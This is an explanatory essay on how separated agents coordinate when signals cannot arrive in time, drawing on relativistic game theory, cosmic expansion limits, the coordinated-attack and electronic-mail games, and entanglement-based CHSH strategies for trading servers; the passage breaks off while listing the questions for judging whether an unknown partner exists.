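# Coordinating without communication across distances that light cannot cross in time

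## When a message cannot arrive in time

Two or more agents face the problem of coordination without communication when each does best by fitting its action to the others' actions, but they cannot exchange messages before acting. An agent here is anything that uses information to choose between actions, such as a person, a computer program, a company or a civilization. Game theorists have studied the problem for decades. Computer scientists encountered it in networks that lose messages, and physicists, astronomers and philosophers have each arrived at versions of it separately.

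No signal can travel faster than light, so better equipment cannot help when even light would arrive too late. This limit differs from common practical obstacles, such as a cut cable or a rule against talking, which somebody could remove.

### The decision-window test

In physics, an event is a particular place at a particular time. Two events are spacelike separated when not even light could travel from either one to the other. Observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two such events came first, whereas all observers agree on the order when a signal could pass between the events.

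For agents who have to choose, this gives a simple test. An agent's decision window is the time between its receiving the information it acts on and the moment it must act. Suppose two agents sit a distance d apart and receive their information at the same time. Light needs d/c to cross the gap, where c is its speed. If the window is shorter than d/c, nothing that either agent has learned can reach the other before the other has acted. A window between d/c and 2d/c leaves room for a message but none for a reply. (If one agent gets its information earlier, its message has a head start, and that head start counts as extra window for the agent at the other end.)

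Whether a message can arrive in time depends on how long the parties have to act relative to the distance between them, so trading servers at two exchanges can be as cut off from each other as people on two planets. *Games in Minkowski Spacetime* (Fourny, 2020) assumes that light takes four minutes at best to travel between Earth and Mars. If a crew on Mars and a controller on Earth must both respond to something within two minutes, each has to choose without hearing from the other. With ten minutes, and the planets at their closest, one can ask a question and get an answer.

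Fourny set out to rebuild game theory on this basis. Textbooks describe two basic kinds of game. In a game in normal form, the players choose "simultaneously", without seeing each other's choices. In a game in extensive form with perfect information, they take turns, as in chess, and each sees every earlier move. In relativity, observers can disagree about whether two distant events are simultaneous, so Fourny instead places each decision at a point in flat spacetime, ignoring gravity. He assumes that an agent making a decision knows every decision in its past light cone, the region from which light could already have reached it. For any two decisions, then, either one agent knows the other's choice or neither knows the other's.

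Suppose Alice decides on Earth at noon, Bob decides on Mars at 12:02, and Carol decides on Earth at 12:10. News of Alice's choice reaches Mars at 12:04, too late for Bob. News of Bob's choice reaches Earth at 12:06. Carol therefore knows both choices when she decides, but Alice and Bob each decide without knowing the other's. We can diagram the game by drawing an arrow from each decision to every decision it can inform. The game of separate rooms has no arrows, and chess has a single chain of them. This game falls between the two, as most real arrangements do.

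Fourny proves that if every agent writes down in advance what it would do at each point where it might have to decide, those plans together determine a single history and hence a single set of payoffs. The ordinary tools of game theory therefore still apply. He also shows that distance cannot explain every kind of ignorance. If Bob knows Alice's decision and Carol knows Bob's, distance cannot be what keeps Alice's decision from Carol, because a signal could have reached her through Bob. If Carol still doesn't know it, somebody kept a secret or lost a message. The perfect-information assumption is generous for the same reason, since somebody still has to send the news that light could carry.

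### Distances that no message will ever cross

A message between Earth and Mars arrives late, but one sent over a large enough distance never arrives, because the accelerating expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out what this would mean for a civilization that spreads from a home galaxy in all directions at an average speed v, written as a fraction of the speed of light.

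The derivation is short. Cosmologists measure in comoving distance, which factors out the expansion so that galaxies keep roughly fixed coordinates. On that measure, light leaving home today can cover at most R_max, about 16.6 billion light years, however long it travels. Olson treats R_max as a budget. Any process spends the distance that light could have covered while it was going on. A ship travelling to a galaxy at distance R spends R/v. Each signal between the new colony and home spends R. If there is time for exactly n signals in succession, the colony sending the first, then

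R_n / v + n R_n = R_max, which gives R_n = v R_max / (1 + v n).

With n = 0, this distance is v R_max, the farthest the civilization ever gets. R_1 is the greatest distance from which a new colony can report home, and R_2 is the greatest distance from which it can report home and receive an answer.

Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so the share of the final civilization lying within R_1 is 1/(1 + v)³. That share is one half when (1 + v)³ = 2, which puts v at the cube root of 2 minus 1, or about 0.26. Above that speed most of the final volume can never signal home at all. As v approaches the speed of light the share within R_1 falls to 1/8, and 7/8 of the volume is silent. A few values from the formula:

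| Expansion speed v | Farthest colonies (billion light years) | Farthest colonies able to report home | Share of final volume that never can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 42% |
| 0.26 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 70% |
| close to 1 | 16.6 | 8.3 | 87.5% |

Colonies that could signal home under slower expansion still can under faster expansion, because R_1 also grows with v. But as v increases, the number of colonies that cannot signal home grows faster than the number that can. By the same budget, home can for a while send signals that will reach a colony beyond R_1 after its founding. The colonists can read these signals but can never answer.

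Nearer galaxies are far less cut off. For NGC 300, about 6 million light years away and the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group (the galaxies bound to the Milky Way by gravity), Olson calculates roughly 2,770 successive signals over all future time. For the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away, the number is about 70. Cosmic expansion sets no limit within the Local Group. These figures assume that today's standard cosmology continues to hold, that v stays constant, and that the civilization does not run into another one. If the expansion proceeds differently, R_max and all the figures will change.

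### Three small games

How much the agents lose by being unable to communicate depends on what they are trying to do. Suppose Alice and Bob must each tune a radio to one of two channels, and all that matters is that they pick the same one. Each cell below gives Alice's payoff, then Bob's.

| Pure matching | Bob: channel 1 | Bob: channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: channel 1** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice: channel 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

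Now suppose they share one channel, but one has to transmit while the other listens. These roles are complementary, meaning that each succeeds only if the other is also filled.

| Complementary roles | Bob: transmit | Bob: listen |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: transmit** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Alice: listen** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The prisoner's dilemma is different again. Here are the payoffs Fourny uses for his players on Earth and Mars:

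| Prisoner's dilemma | Bob: cooperate | Bob: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Alice: defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. The matching game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both agents tune to channel 1 and one in which both tune to channel 2. The roles game also has two, one for each way of dividing the work. Game theorists call this a coordination game, meaning a game with several equilibria in which each agent does best by fitting its choice to the other's.

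Rational agents get stuck because there are two equilibria. Alice should pick channel 1 if she thinks Bob probably will, and Bob should pick it if he thinks she probably will, but the payoffs give neither of them a reason to expect channel 1 over channel 2. Channel 1 would be stable if they both expected it, but that doesn't give them a reason to expect it. If both toss a coin, they match half the time, and with a hundred channels, picking at random works one time in a hundred. A single message from Alice reading "channel 1" would settle the matter, because she has no reason to lie and Bob has no reason to go elsewhere.

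The prisoner's dilemma does not pose this problem, because Alice and Bob each get more by defecting, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, although both would be better off cooperating. A message does not obviously help, since each would still gain by breaking any promise it contained. Whether it matters that Alice and Bob reason alike is a separate dispute that belongs to the theory of evidence and choice.

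### Why some messages are not enough

In the radio game, a poor channel is always better than none, because a lost message leaves Alice and Bob no worse off than before. This may not hold when a player who acts alone loses a lot, and the reason involves common knowledge. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

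*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) uses the coordinated attack problem, which comes from the computer scientist Jim Gray, to explain the difficulty. Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops above a valley that the enemy holds. They win if they attack together, but if only one attacks, it loses. The generals have no plan yet, and they can communicate only through a messenger who needs an hour to cross and may be captured. General A sends a message to attack at dawn, and it arrives. General B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows, and A will not attack until he does. So B sends the messenger back with a confirmation, which also arrives. But B cannot tell that it arrived, and he knows that A will not attack without it, so he needs a confirmation of his confirmation. Each confirmation requires another in the same way,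 so the generals never attack, even if every message arrives.

The proof is by induction. Suppose k delivered messages are not enough to guarantee a joint attack but k + 1 are. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan never allows one general to attack alone, the other must attack even if that message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and k messages were enough, which contradicts the assumption. Zero messages are not enough, because B has not heard of the attack, so no number is enough. A guaranteed joint attack needs all the levels of knowledge at once, and each delivered message adds at most one.

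Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, accept, up to a point, that the generals can do very well without certainty if messengers nearly always get through. In their version, only A knows whether the enemy is prepared, and a joint attack succeeds only if the enemy is unprepared. To illustrate the limit, suppose the enemy is prepared with probability 10% and each message is lost with probability 1%. A successful attack is worth 1 to each general, a failed attack is worth −10 to each general who takes part, and staying in camp is worth 0.

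If the generals simply follow orders, the best orders are for A to attack whenever the enemy is unprepared and for B to attack if he has received at least one message. When the enemy is unprepared, they succeed 99% of the time. That is an excellent result on average, and it does not require common knowledge.

The generals can fail to coordinate when each decides for himself, on the night, in his own interest. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes this problem with two players whose computers automatically confirm each message until one is lost. In the generals' version, if B has heard nothing, either the enemy is prepared or A's message was lost. On the numbers above, the probability that the enemy is prepared is about 92%, so B stays in camp. If A has sent his message and received no confirmation, either his message or B's reply was lost. The loss of his message is slightly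 more likely, at 50.25%, because B replies only if the message arrives. A therefore faces a better than even chance that B has heard nothing and is staying in camp. With 10 to lose and 1 to gain, A stays in camp as well. B, having received one message and no further confirmation, can run the same calculation about A, and the reasoning repeats for each further message. In the only equilibrium, nobody attacks however many messages arrive, and making the channel more reliable does not help.

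The conclusion depends on particular features of the set-up, and these are the useful part for distant partners. Morris and Shin point out that the generals cannot commit to a rule beforehand, and that each would rather the other were left attacking alone. If either of these changes, attack becomes possible again. For example, if being left behind in camp is as bad for a general as attacking alone, so that their interests coincide, there is an equilibrium with almost certain attack under any system of messages, provided the enemy is unprepared with high enough probability. (With the illustrative payoffs, the 10% risk that the enemy is prepared is too large for their general bound to guarantee this, but a risk of one in a thousand would be small enough.) The unravelling also requires each general to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on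 without end, which is a lot to ask of real people.

An odder solution is to send fewer messages. Suppose A sends one message when the enemy is unprepared, and B sends no confirmation. A knows there is a 1% chance that B never heard, but his expected payoff from attacking is still 0.99 − 0.10, or 0.89, so he attacks. B attacks if the message comes. The extra confirmations caused the problem in the electronic mail game. When A expects no reply, he learns nothing from silence, but when he expects one, its absence alarms him.

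Morris and Shin explain the difference through common p-belief, a weaker form of common knowledge in which everyone believes something with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. An attack here needs common belief at about 91%. The single message produces it at 99%, but the chain of confirmations never produces it even at 50%. *Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of the game, extends Rubinstein's two-player result to more realistic message timing and to more players.

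Uncertainty about delay can prevent coordination even when no message is lost. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after a short delay, but the generals have no synchronized clocks and B cannot tell which happened. In Morris and Shin's model, each general gains for every second that both are attacking and loses heavily for every second that he attacks alone. A does not know whether B got the message at once or after the delay, so after sending it he prefers to wait for B's planned waiting time plus the delay. B, who has the same doubt, prefers to wait exactly as long after receipt as A waits after sending. No pair of waiting times satisfies both, so again the only equilibrium is never to attack. If the generals had been willing to follow orders, the same uncertainty would have led only to a moment of fighting alone at the start.

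In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) think part of the problem comes from the traditional definition, which requires everyone to come to know a thing at the same instant. They propose defining common knowledge by what each agent knows at a particular event, such as when A sends the message and when B receives it. On this definition, a note sent by a carrier pigeon that always arrives is common knowledge between sender and receiver, even if the flight takes seven or eight hours. In their example, the attack is at sundown, each general needs an hour to prepare, and A sends an emissary around noon who is certain to arrive within two hours. It is an equilibrium for A to prepare when she sends the emissary and for B to prepare when he meets him.

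This seems right, and it does not conflict with what Morris and Shin found. Both generals can see the sun go down, so neither has to time the attack by the emissary's arrival, whereas in the other story they had only the message to time it by. Gonczarowski and Moses also do not change the conclusion of the electronic mail game, since a message that may never arrive does not create common knowledge on their definition either. For an agent with a deadline, a message that may arrive too late is like one that may never arrive. A guarantee that the message will arrive before the deadline would help, but nobody can give one across a spacelike separation.

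### What agents can use instead

Agents can have common knowledge without exchanging messages. Halpern and Moses, borrowing from the psychologists Clark and Marshall, give two other sources. One is belonging to the same community, as licensed drivers all know what a red light means. For machines, the equivalent is whatever their makers install before they join the network. This is **preparation**, and it is available to any partners who were once in the same place or came from the same workshop. They can fix a rule for every situation they foresee, and being bound to follow it removes the second thoughts that prevent coordination in the electronic mail game.

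The other source is **shared observations**. Agents too far apart to talk may still be able to see the same event. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, Dimitri (2003) changes Rubinstein's game so that a mediator informs both players symmetrically, instead of one player informing the other. The players can then coordinate on the riskier, more rewarding action if messages are lost rarely enough.

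Shared observations can fail as a guide when the options are finely graded. Morris and Shin imagine the two generals in peacetime, meeting somewhere on a long street. They prefer the open-air bar at one end in dry weather and the restaurant at the other end in wet weather. One general sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is occasionally wrong. On a dry day, the general who sees the weather should stand slightly towards the restaurant, in case the forecast is mistaken. The other general adjusts for that, the first adjusts in turn, and this continues until the dry-day spot and the wet-day spot are the same. However accurate the forecast, if it is ever wrong, the only stable arrangement is to meet at the same spot in all weather. If the generals could choose only between the bar and the restaurant, they could still use the weather to coordinate, provided the forecast was wrong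 rarely enough.

Strangers who prepared nothing and have seen nothing in common may still have **shared ideas of prominence**. If one channel in a hundred looks special to Alice, and she expects it to look special to Bob, she has a reason to choose it beyond the payoffs. In the roles game this can backfire, since both agents will transmit if transmitting seems the obvious choice to each of them.

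The last resource is **similar reasoning**. An agent who believes that a distant agent thinks much as it does can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose, though neither choice causes the other. This is the most disputed of the four resources, and it has the weakest physical requirements. In principle, it would apply even to a colony beyond Olson's R_1, whose choices no one at home will ever see.

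## Partners who can prepare before they separate

Once partners have agreed on a rule for every situation they foresee, each can act on its own information alone. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner worked out the theory of such groups, which they called teams. The members of a team have different information but share one goal, so none has a reason to break the agreement. If one member could do better by changing only its own rule, the whole team would do better too, so the best set of rules is always a Nash equilibrium.

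### The best rule fixed in advance

Ding and Xu (2026), in *Quantum Telepathy*, give an example from radio networks, presented here with illustrative numbers. Alice and Bob each have a transmitter that can use channel 1 or channel 2, and each channel carries at most 10 units of data. In each round, each of them gets a light load of 3 units or a heavy load of 6, with equal probability, and must pick a channel before learning the other's load. They want to share one channel whenever both loads fit, so that the other channel stays free. Only two heavy loads are too much for one channel, so Alice and Bob succeed if they pick different channels when both loads are heavy and the same channel otherwise.

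A rule for Alice specifies a channel for a light load and a channel for a heavy load. She has four possible rules and so does Bob, which makes sixteen plans in all. These are two of the best:

| Alice's load | Bob's load | Channels must be | Both always use channel 1 | Alice always uses 1, Bob uses 1 if light and 2 if heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| light | light | the same | success | success |
| light | heavy | the same | success | failure |
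| heavy | light | the same | success | success |
| heavy | heavy | different | failure | success |

Each plan succeeds 75% of the time, and no plan does better. To succeed in all four cases, Alice's light-load channel would have to match Bob's channels for both light and heavy loads, so Bob would have to use the same channel for both. Alice's heavy-load channel would have to match Bob's light-load channel, and therefore his heavy-load channel too. But the channels have to differ when both loads are heavy, so every plan fails in at least one of the four cases.

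Alice and Bob can at least choose which case to give up, and the right choice depends on how often each case comes up. If each load is heavy 30% of the time, both are heavy in 9% of rounds, and always using channel 1 succeeds in the other 91%. The other plan in the table fails when only Bob's load is heavy, which happens in 21% of rounds.

Shared random numbers cannot raise Alice and Bob's average score above that of their best fixed plan, as Ding and Jiang (2024) explain in *Coordinating Decisions via Quantum Telepathy*. Suppose Alice and Bob each take a copy of the same list of random digits and let the day's digit decide which plan to follow. Once they have read the digit, they are following a fixed pair of rules. Their average over many days is therefore an average of the scores of those fixed pairs, which cannot exceed the highest of them. If they switch evenly between a plan that scores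 75% and one that scores 50%, they average 62.5%, so they would do better to follow the first plan every day. Private dice don't help either, because each partner could have rolled them before leaving and written down the results.

Shared random digits can protect Alice and Bob when they do not know how likely each case is, or when an opponent who cannot see the digits chooses the loads. For each of the four cases, there is a plan that fails only in that case. If Alice and Bob use the digits to pick one of these four plans at random, they succeed 75% of the time whichever case comes up. Their average when all four cases are equally likely is still 75%.

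### Taking a copy of the partner along

A table of rules works only for situations the partners foresaw. A civilization that sends a colony to another star cannot list everything the colonists will face over the next million years, but it could send its decision makers along instead of a list of decisions.

Before the colony ship leaves, the colonists and their parent civilization copy or simulate the leaders whose decisions matter, and each side keeps simulations of the other's leaders. The method relies on a computation giving the same result wherever and whenever anyone runs it. When either side faces a hard choice, it describes the choice to the simulated leaders and takes their answer into account. Both sides also have to agree in advance on how much weight to give this advice, since the living and the simulated leaders may disagree.

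Suppose an alien civilization threatens to destroy the colony unless the colonists hand over some of their resources. The colonists ask their simulated parents whether to give in, and the parents say no. If the real parents would also refuse in the same position, the two civilizations act as one agent with a single policy on threats, even though neither may learn of a threat to the other for centuries. The same arrangement could keep a colony from doing things its founders considered monstrous, or two branches of one civilization from going to war.

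A simulation can show what the parents would decide given certain facts, but it contains nothing they have observed since the ship left. If Alice carried a perfect copy of Bob, she could learn what he does with a heavy load, which she already knows from their plan, but not whether his load is heavy today. A copy therefore extends the table of rules to situations that nobody foresaw, but the 75% limit still applies.

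The copies also go out of date. The parents and the colonists have different experiences after they part, and these experiences change what they value and how they decide. After ten thousand years, even a simulation that faithfully represents the parents as they were at departure may no longer resemble the living parents. Small inaccuracies in the simulations can also add up over long periods and across many decision makers. The originals may die or lose power, leaving the colonists to coordinate with simulations of people who are no longer in charge.

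Some of these problems have partial remedies. If a simulation gives the original's answer 90% of the time and its errors are random, the colonists can ask the same question nine times and take the majority answer, which will be right more than 99.9% of the time. Repetition doesn't correct drift, because a simulation that differs systematically from the living parents will give the same wrong answer every time. Backups can replace leaders who die, or the leaders can train successors to decide as they would. The two sides can also make contact periodically and exchange new simulations. A colony at Alpha Centauri, about four light years away, might do this every century or so. Across the largest distances there is no time for such exchanges. By Olson's formula, a civilization expanding at close to the speed of light can receive a report and send back an answer within only 1/27 of its final volume.

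Colonies farther away can stay coordinated only if something in them does not change. The founders could freeze the values and reasoning methods of the leaders, or write them into a constitution that machines enforce. But if only the leaders' values stay fixed, ordinary citizens will go on changing and may end up with rulers whose outlook nobody shares. To prevent that, the founders would have to freeze everybody's values, which would end the moral and political change that has gone on for most of human history. Civilizations also set up colonies to protect themselves, because a disaster that destroys one planet may spare another, but colonies that all decide in the same way will make the same mistakes.

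Freezing values could also preserve a bad idea. Suppose our ancestors had believed that society would collapse unless they sacrificed people to a rain god, and had bound all their descendants to continue. Defenders of freezing can answer that these ancestors were wrong about a fact. If they had fixed only the aim of keeping society alive, their descendants could have learned that the sacrifices did nothing and stopped. A civilization with fixed aims can still change its plans as it learns. But this answer does not help if the ancestors valued sacrifice for its own sake. The founders could instead send a record of their reasoning, so that their descendants could retrace it and make up their own minds. The descendants might then end up with values that the founders would find horrifying, which is the risk that makes some people want to freeze values.

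Another objection is that all this is control and has little to do with coordination. If the parents and colonists already want the same things, they hardly need the scheme, and if they want different things, one side is imposing its wishes on the other. The first half seems wrong, because Alice and Bob want exactly the same thing and still have trouble choosing channels. The second half is harder to answer, because colonists born after the ship left never agreed to the scheme.

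### The CHSH game

Copies were meant for situations that the partners could not foresee. Alice and Bob foresaw all four of their possible situations, and even their best plan fails in one, so copies would not help them. To do better, they need a different kind of preparation.

Their radio problem is a nonlocal game, a task in which separated partners receive different inputs and are scored on their joint outputs without communicating. This particular game is named after the physicists John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. In its usual form, Alice receives a bit x and Bob a bit y, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Alice answers with a bit a and Bob with a bit b. They win if

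a ⊕ b = x · y,

where ⊕ gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The answers must match unless both inputs are 1. For the transmitters, an input of 1 is a heavy load, and the answer is the choice of channel.

The 75% limit on ordinary plans is a Bell inequality, named after the physicist John Bell. Alice and Bob can exceed it if they prepare pairs of entangled particles and each keep one from every pair. Entangled particles have a joint quantum state that cannot be described by giving each particle its own state. If the particles are photons, each partner can measure a photon's polarization along any angle and gets 0 or 1. For a suitable entangled pair, the two results match with probability cos²θ, where θ is the difference between the two angles.

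Alice and Bob use a fresh pair in each round. Alice measures at 0° if her load is light and 45° if it is heavy. Bob measures at 22.5° if his load is light and −22.5° if it is heavy. Each then uses the channel that their result indicates.

| Alice's load | Bob's load | Difference in angle | Chance that results match | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| light (0°) | light (22.5°) | 22.5° | 85.4% | 85.4% |
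| light (0°) | heavy (−22.5°) | 22.5° | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| heavy (45°) | light (22.5°) | 22.5° | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| heavy (45°) | heavy (−22.5°) | 67.5° | 14.6% | 85.4% |

In the last row the partners need different results, and they get them 85.4% of the time. An ordinary plan always succeeds in three of the four cases and always fails in the other, whereas here the partners can succeed or fail in any of them.

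No other quantum method does better. For each pair of loads, let E be the chance that the results match minus the chance that they differ, and write E₀₁, for example, for the case where only Bob's load is heavy. The overall chance of success is then 1/2 + S/8, where

S = E₀₀ + E₀₁ + E₁₀ − E₁₁.

Ding and Jiang cite a theorem by the mathematician Boris Tsirelson, from which it follows that each E is the dot product of two arrows of length 1, one for Alice's setting and one for Bob's. Call Alice's arrows u₀ and u₁ and Bob's v₀ and v₁. Then

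S = u₀ · (v₀ + v₁) + u₁ · (v₀ − v₁),

which is at most the length of v₀ + v₁ plus the length of v₀ − v₁. The squares of these two lengths always add up to 4, so the lengths themselves add up to at most 2√2. That gives a maximum success rate of 1/2 + √2/4, or about 85.4%. For a fixed plan, the arrows are just the numbers 1 and −1, S is at most 2, and the limit is 75%.

Entanglement does not carry a message between Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice's load is light. Whether Bob's load is light or heavy, he gets 0 half the time and 1 half the time. When he gets 0, Alice gets 0 with probability 85.4%, and when he gets 1, she gets 0 with probability 14.6%, so overall she gets 0 exactly half the time. She also gets 0 half the time if her load is heavy. Her result therefore tells her nothing about Bob's load, and he cannot choose his result to tell her something. The pattern appears only when someone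 compares the two sets of results, which takes an ordinary message. Ding and Xu call the effect quantum telepathy but stress that it involves no communication faster than light.

The advantage is proven mathematically, and experiments have supported the physics behind it. Physicists first exceeded a Bell limit with entangled particles about half a century ago. In 2015, several groups did so with measurements too quick for a light-speed signal to pass between the two sides, and with detectors that missed too few particles for the losses to explain the result. One group used electron spins 1.3 kilometers apart.

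### Two trading servers

The first practical proposals concern trading firms with servers at more than one exchange. The data centers of the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq are 56.3 km apart, so light takes at least 188 microseconds to travel between them. A server inside either building can trade within about 1 microsecond of receiving a signal, so a firm's two servers have far too little time to exchange a message before deciding what to do.

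Ding and Jiang imagine a firm that stands ready both to buy and to sell stock X at one exchange and stock Y at another, with a server at each. Each server sends a buy order and a sell order, one just after the other, and must decide which to send first because the first is slightly more likely to go through. The two stocks usually rise and fall together, so the firm reduces its risk if one server sends its buy order first and the other sends its sell order first. If the stocks begin to move in opposite directions, the servers should make the same choice. Each server watches its own exchange for signs of this. In the simplest version, the firm wants the servers to make the same choice only if both detect the signs.

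This is the CHSH game with "same" and "different" exchanged, and one server can undo the exchange by reversing its answers. How much entanglement helps depends on the probability p that a server detects the signs, which Ding and Jiang assume to be the same at both exchanges and independent between them. If p is at most one half, the best fixed plan makes the right pair of decisions with probability 1 − p². With entanglement the probability becomes

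1/2 + (1 − 2p(1 − p))/√2,

as long as p is more than 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. The results are symmetrical around one half, so the upper end of the range is about 0.707. Outside it, entanglement adds nothing.

| Chance p of a signal at each exchange | Best fixed plan | Best plan with entanglement | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 91.0% | 91.0% | 0.01 |
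| 0.4 | 84.0% | 86.8% | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 75.0% | 85.4% | 10.4 |
| 0.6 | 84.0% | 86.8% | 2.8 |

The full gain of ten points appears only when all four cases are equally likely. The gain falls off quickly as the cases become less equal, because a fixed plan can be chosen to fail only in the rarest case. When that case is rare enough, the plan hardly ever fails.

Lost photons reduce the gain further. A server that does not receive its photon must use a fixed rule, and it has no information about whether the other server has done the same. Ding and Jiang work through a variant in which p is 0.3 and the firm gives partial credit for deciding alike when only one server detects the signs. The best fixed plan scores 0.79 on average. Entanglement raises the score to about 0.792 if 95% of the photons arrive at each end, but the gain disappears if fewer than about 94% arrive.

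For two partners with two possible inputs each, entanglement can help only if at least two thirds of the photons arrive, which limits each partner to about 10 km from the source in the best optical fiber. A source halfway between these exchanges would be 28 km from each, so too few photons would arrive. Ding and Jiang suggest storing the entanglement in quantum memories at the two ends instead. The memories would signal to each server when both halves of an entangled pair were ready. Each pair of memories would supply about 240 entangled pairs a second, so the firm would need about 4,300 pairs of memories to use entanglement a million times a second. It could also use fewer and follow a fixed plan whenever no entangled pair was ready.

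Ding and Jiang call their trading scenario a toy model. They prove that entanglement helps in any problem of this form if p is in the right range, but do not show that such a problem arises in any market.

### Changing conditions and partial communication

Real markets also change. Li, Kikura and colleagues (2026), in *Operational criteria for quantum advantage in latency-constrained nonlocal games*, point out that the partners can play a given game only while the odds and payoffs stay the same. That may be too short a time for a higher average win rate to show. In the CHSH game, partners with a fixed plan will win at least 17 of 20 rounds about 23% of the time by luck alone, but at least 85 of 100 rounds only about 1% of the time. Entangled pairs therefore have to be supplied fast enough for the partners to play many rounds before conditions change. Li and colleagues, who are affiliated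 with the quantum hardware company NanoQT, propose a network of trapped atoms, not yet a working system, that would support about 8,000 decisions a second over 50 km of fiber, with each decision taking about a microsecond.

The picture also changes when there are more than two partners, because some may be close enough to talk. Ding, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Nonlocality under Latency Constraints*, study three partners in a line, with A and B close together and C farther off. Suppose that light takes 10 microseconds from A to B, 40 from B to C and 50 from A to C, and that all three receive their information at the same moment. What they can do then depends on the decision window:

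| Decision window | Who can exchange messages |
|---|---|
| under 10 microseconds | nobody |
| 10 to 40 microseconds | A and B |
| 40 to 50 microseconds | A and B, B and C |
| over 50 microseconds | everybody |

If they have 20 microseconds to act, A and B can tell each other their inputs and win a CHSH game every time. Without entanglement, A and C still can't win more than 75% of the time, and neither can B and C. Entanglement therefore stops helping two partners once they have time to communicate, but it can still help a larger group in which only some pairs can.

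Ding and colleagues call these latency-constrained games. Partners who can communicate may send each other quantum particles as well as ordinary messages, which makes new strategies possible. The researchers also prove that if everyone receives information only at the start and acts only at the end, one round of communication can come arbitrarily close to anything several rounds could achieve. A trading firm could in principle use the framework to find the lowest risk or highest payoff attainable within a given time, with and without entanglement.

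### Tests on market data

In *Testing Quantum Advantage in High-Frequency Trading with Market-Derived Nonlocal Games*, Zhu, Pankovich and colleagues (2026) looked for a quantum advantage in historical prices, with mostly negative results. Those results are somewhat more credible because the researchers all work at IonQ, which builds quantum computers and would benefit if traders wanted entanglement.

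Two simulated trading agents deal in AMD, Intel and Micron shares. One watches NYSE Arca and Cboe BZX, and the other watches NYSE Arca and Nasdaq. If buyers at one of an agent's exchanges offer more than sellers ask at the other, the agent can buy at the lower price and sell at the higher. Each agent has to decide immediately whether to trade or hold back. Because both use NYSE Arca, they can compete for the same shares.

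Zhu and colleagues divided twenty unusually volatile trading days between August 2024 and March 2026 into windows of a tenth of a second. Each window in which at least one agent had an opportunity counted as a round. They replayed the record under every combination of trading and holding back to find the average profit in each case. From these averages they calculated the best fixed plan and a ceiling that no quantum strategy could exceed. On the real data, the ceiling was no higher than the best fixed plan, to within the precision of the calculation.

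The agents seldom had much to coordinate. In this game, entanglement helps only when they have opportunities in different stocks at the same time, which happened in 6 of about 4,170 rounds over the twenty days. Collisions between the agents cost little, averaging at most $2.60 each at the delays Zhu and colleagues tested. A trade in one stock also barely moved the price of another.

Zhu and colleagues then changed the data to find conditions under which entanglement would help. For April 9, 2025, they added 1,862 artificial rounds to the 359 real ones, so that the agents had opportunities in different stocks 60% of the time. They gave the agents a $50 bonus for trading different stocks together and charged them $200 for each collision. The measured effect of one stock on another was worth about one cent, so the bonus was about 5,000 times too large. With a $1 bonus, entanglement gave no advantage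 at any penalty they tried.

On the altered record for that day, the quantum strategy earned 8% more than the best fixed plan. Over all twenty altered days, the average gain was 9.4%, compared with a predicted 11.2%. A theoretical advantage can therefore survive some of the complications of placing orders, such as finding that the shares on offer have already gone. But this doesn't show that a firm could have earned the money, since most of the opportunities were artificial and the bonuses were imaginary. The entanglement was also simulated, by software that drew results at random from the probabilities quantum mechanics predicts.

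Live trading would require further tests. Zhu and colleagues suggest trying a live signal feed next and leave a run on a real quantum network for future work. Other groups have entangled quantum memories over 25 and 35 km of installed fiber, which is about the right distance, but not yet at the required rate. Ding and Xu are more optimistic and say that existing hardware can give trading firms an advantage. But they rely partly on a rough calculation by Ding and Jiang, which assumes the toy model's payoffs. Better hardware would not help with the payoffs that Zhu and colleagues measured, because entanglement gives no advantage in a game with those payoffs.

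### Entanglement after a long separation

The trading servers can receive new entangled pairs all day, since the pairs only have to arrive before the market signals do. Partners who are cut off altogether have a harder problem. Ding and Xu give the example of drones exploring an underwater cave, whose walls block their signals. The drones have to meet at one of several checkpoints, and each must choose a route with no information about where the others are. Researchers have found many versions of this meeting problem in which entanglement raises the chance of success, and they have run the necessary quantum operations on a laboratory device. But the cave walls may also block the photons needed to entangle the drones.

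Such partners would have to bring their entanglement with them, and it usually decays quickly. Ding and Xu do not expect long-lived quantum memories in the near term. Each entangled pair can also be used for only one decision, because measuring the particles destroys the entanglement. A colony ship beyond the reach of new supplies would need one stored particle for each decision it expected to coordinate this way, and its partners at home would have to keep the matching particles.

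## Judging whether an unknown partner exists and is trying to coordinate

Partners who prepared together know that the other side existed when they parted, but strangers don't know even that. Before committing resources to any scheme to coordinate with a stranger, an agent has to estimate the chance that somebody else exists and is trying to coordinate in a matching way.

### Four questions and a break-even rule

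Suppose Alice is deciding whether to spend a year listening for a radio signal from an unknown civilization, which we can call Bob. Her year pays off only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Does Bob exist within reach? For radio, he must be close enough for his signal to arrive.
2. Can he act? He needs a transmitter that was working at the right time.
3. Has he inferred that agents like Alice exist? Otherwise he has no reason to signal to them.
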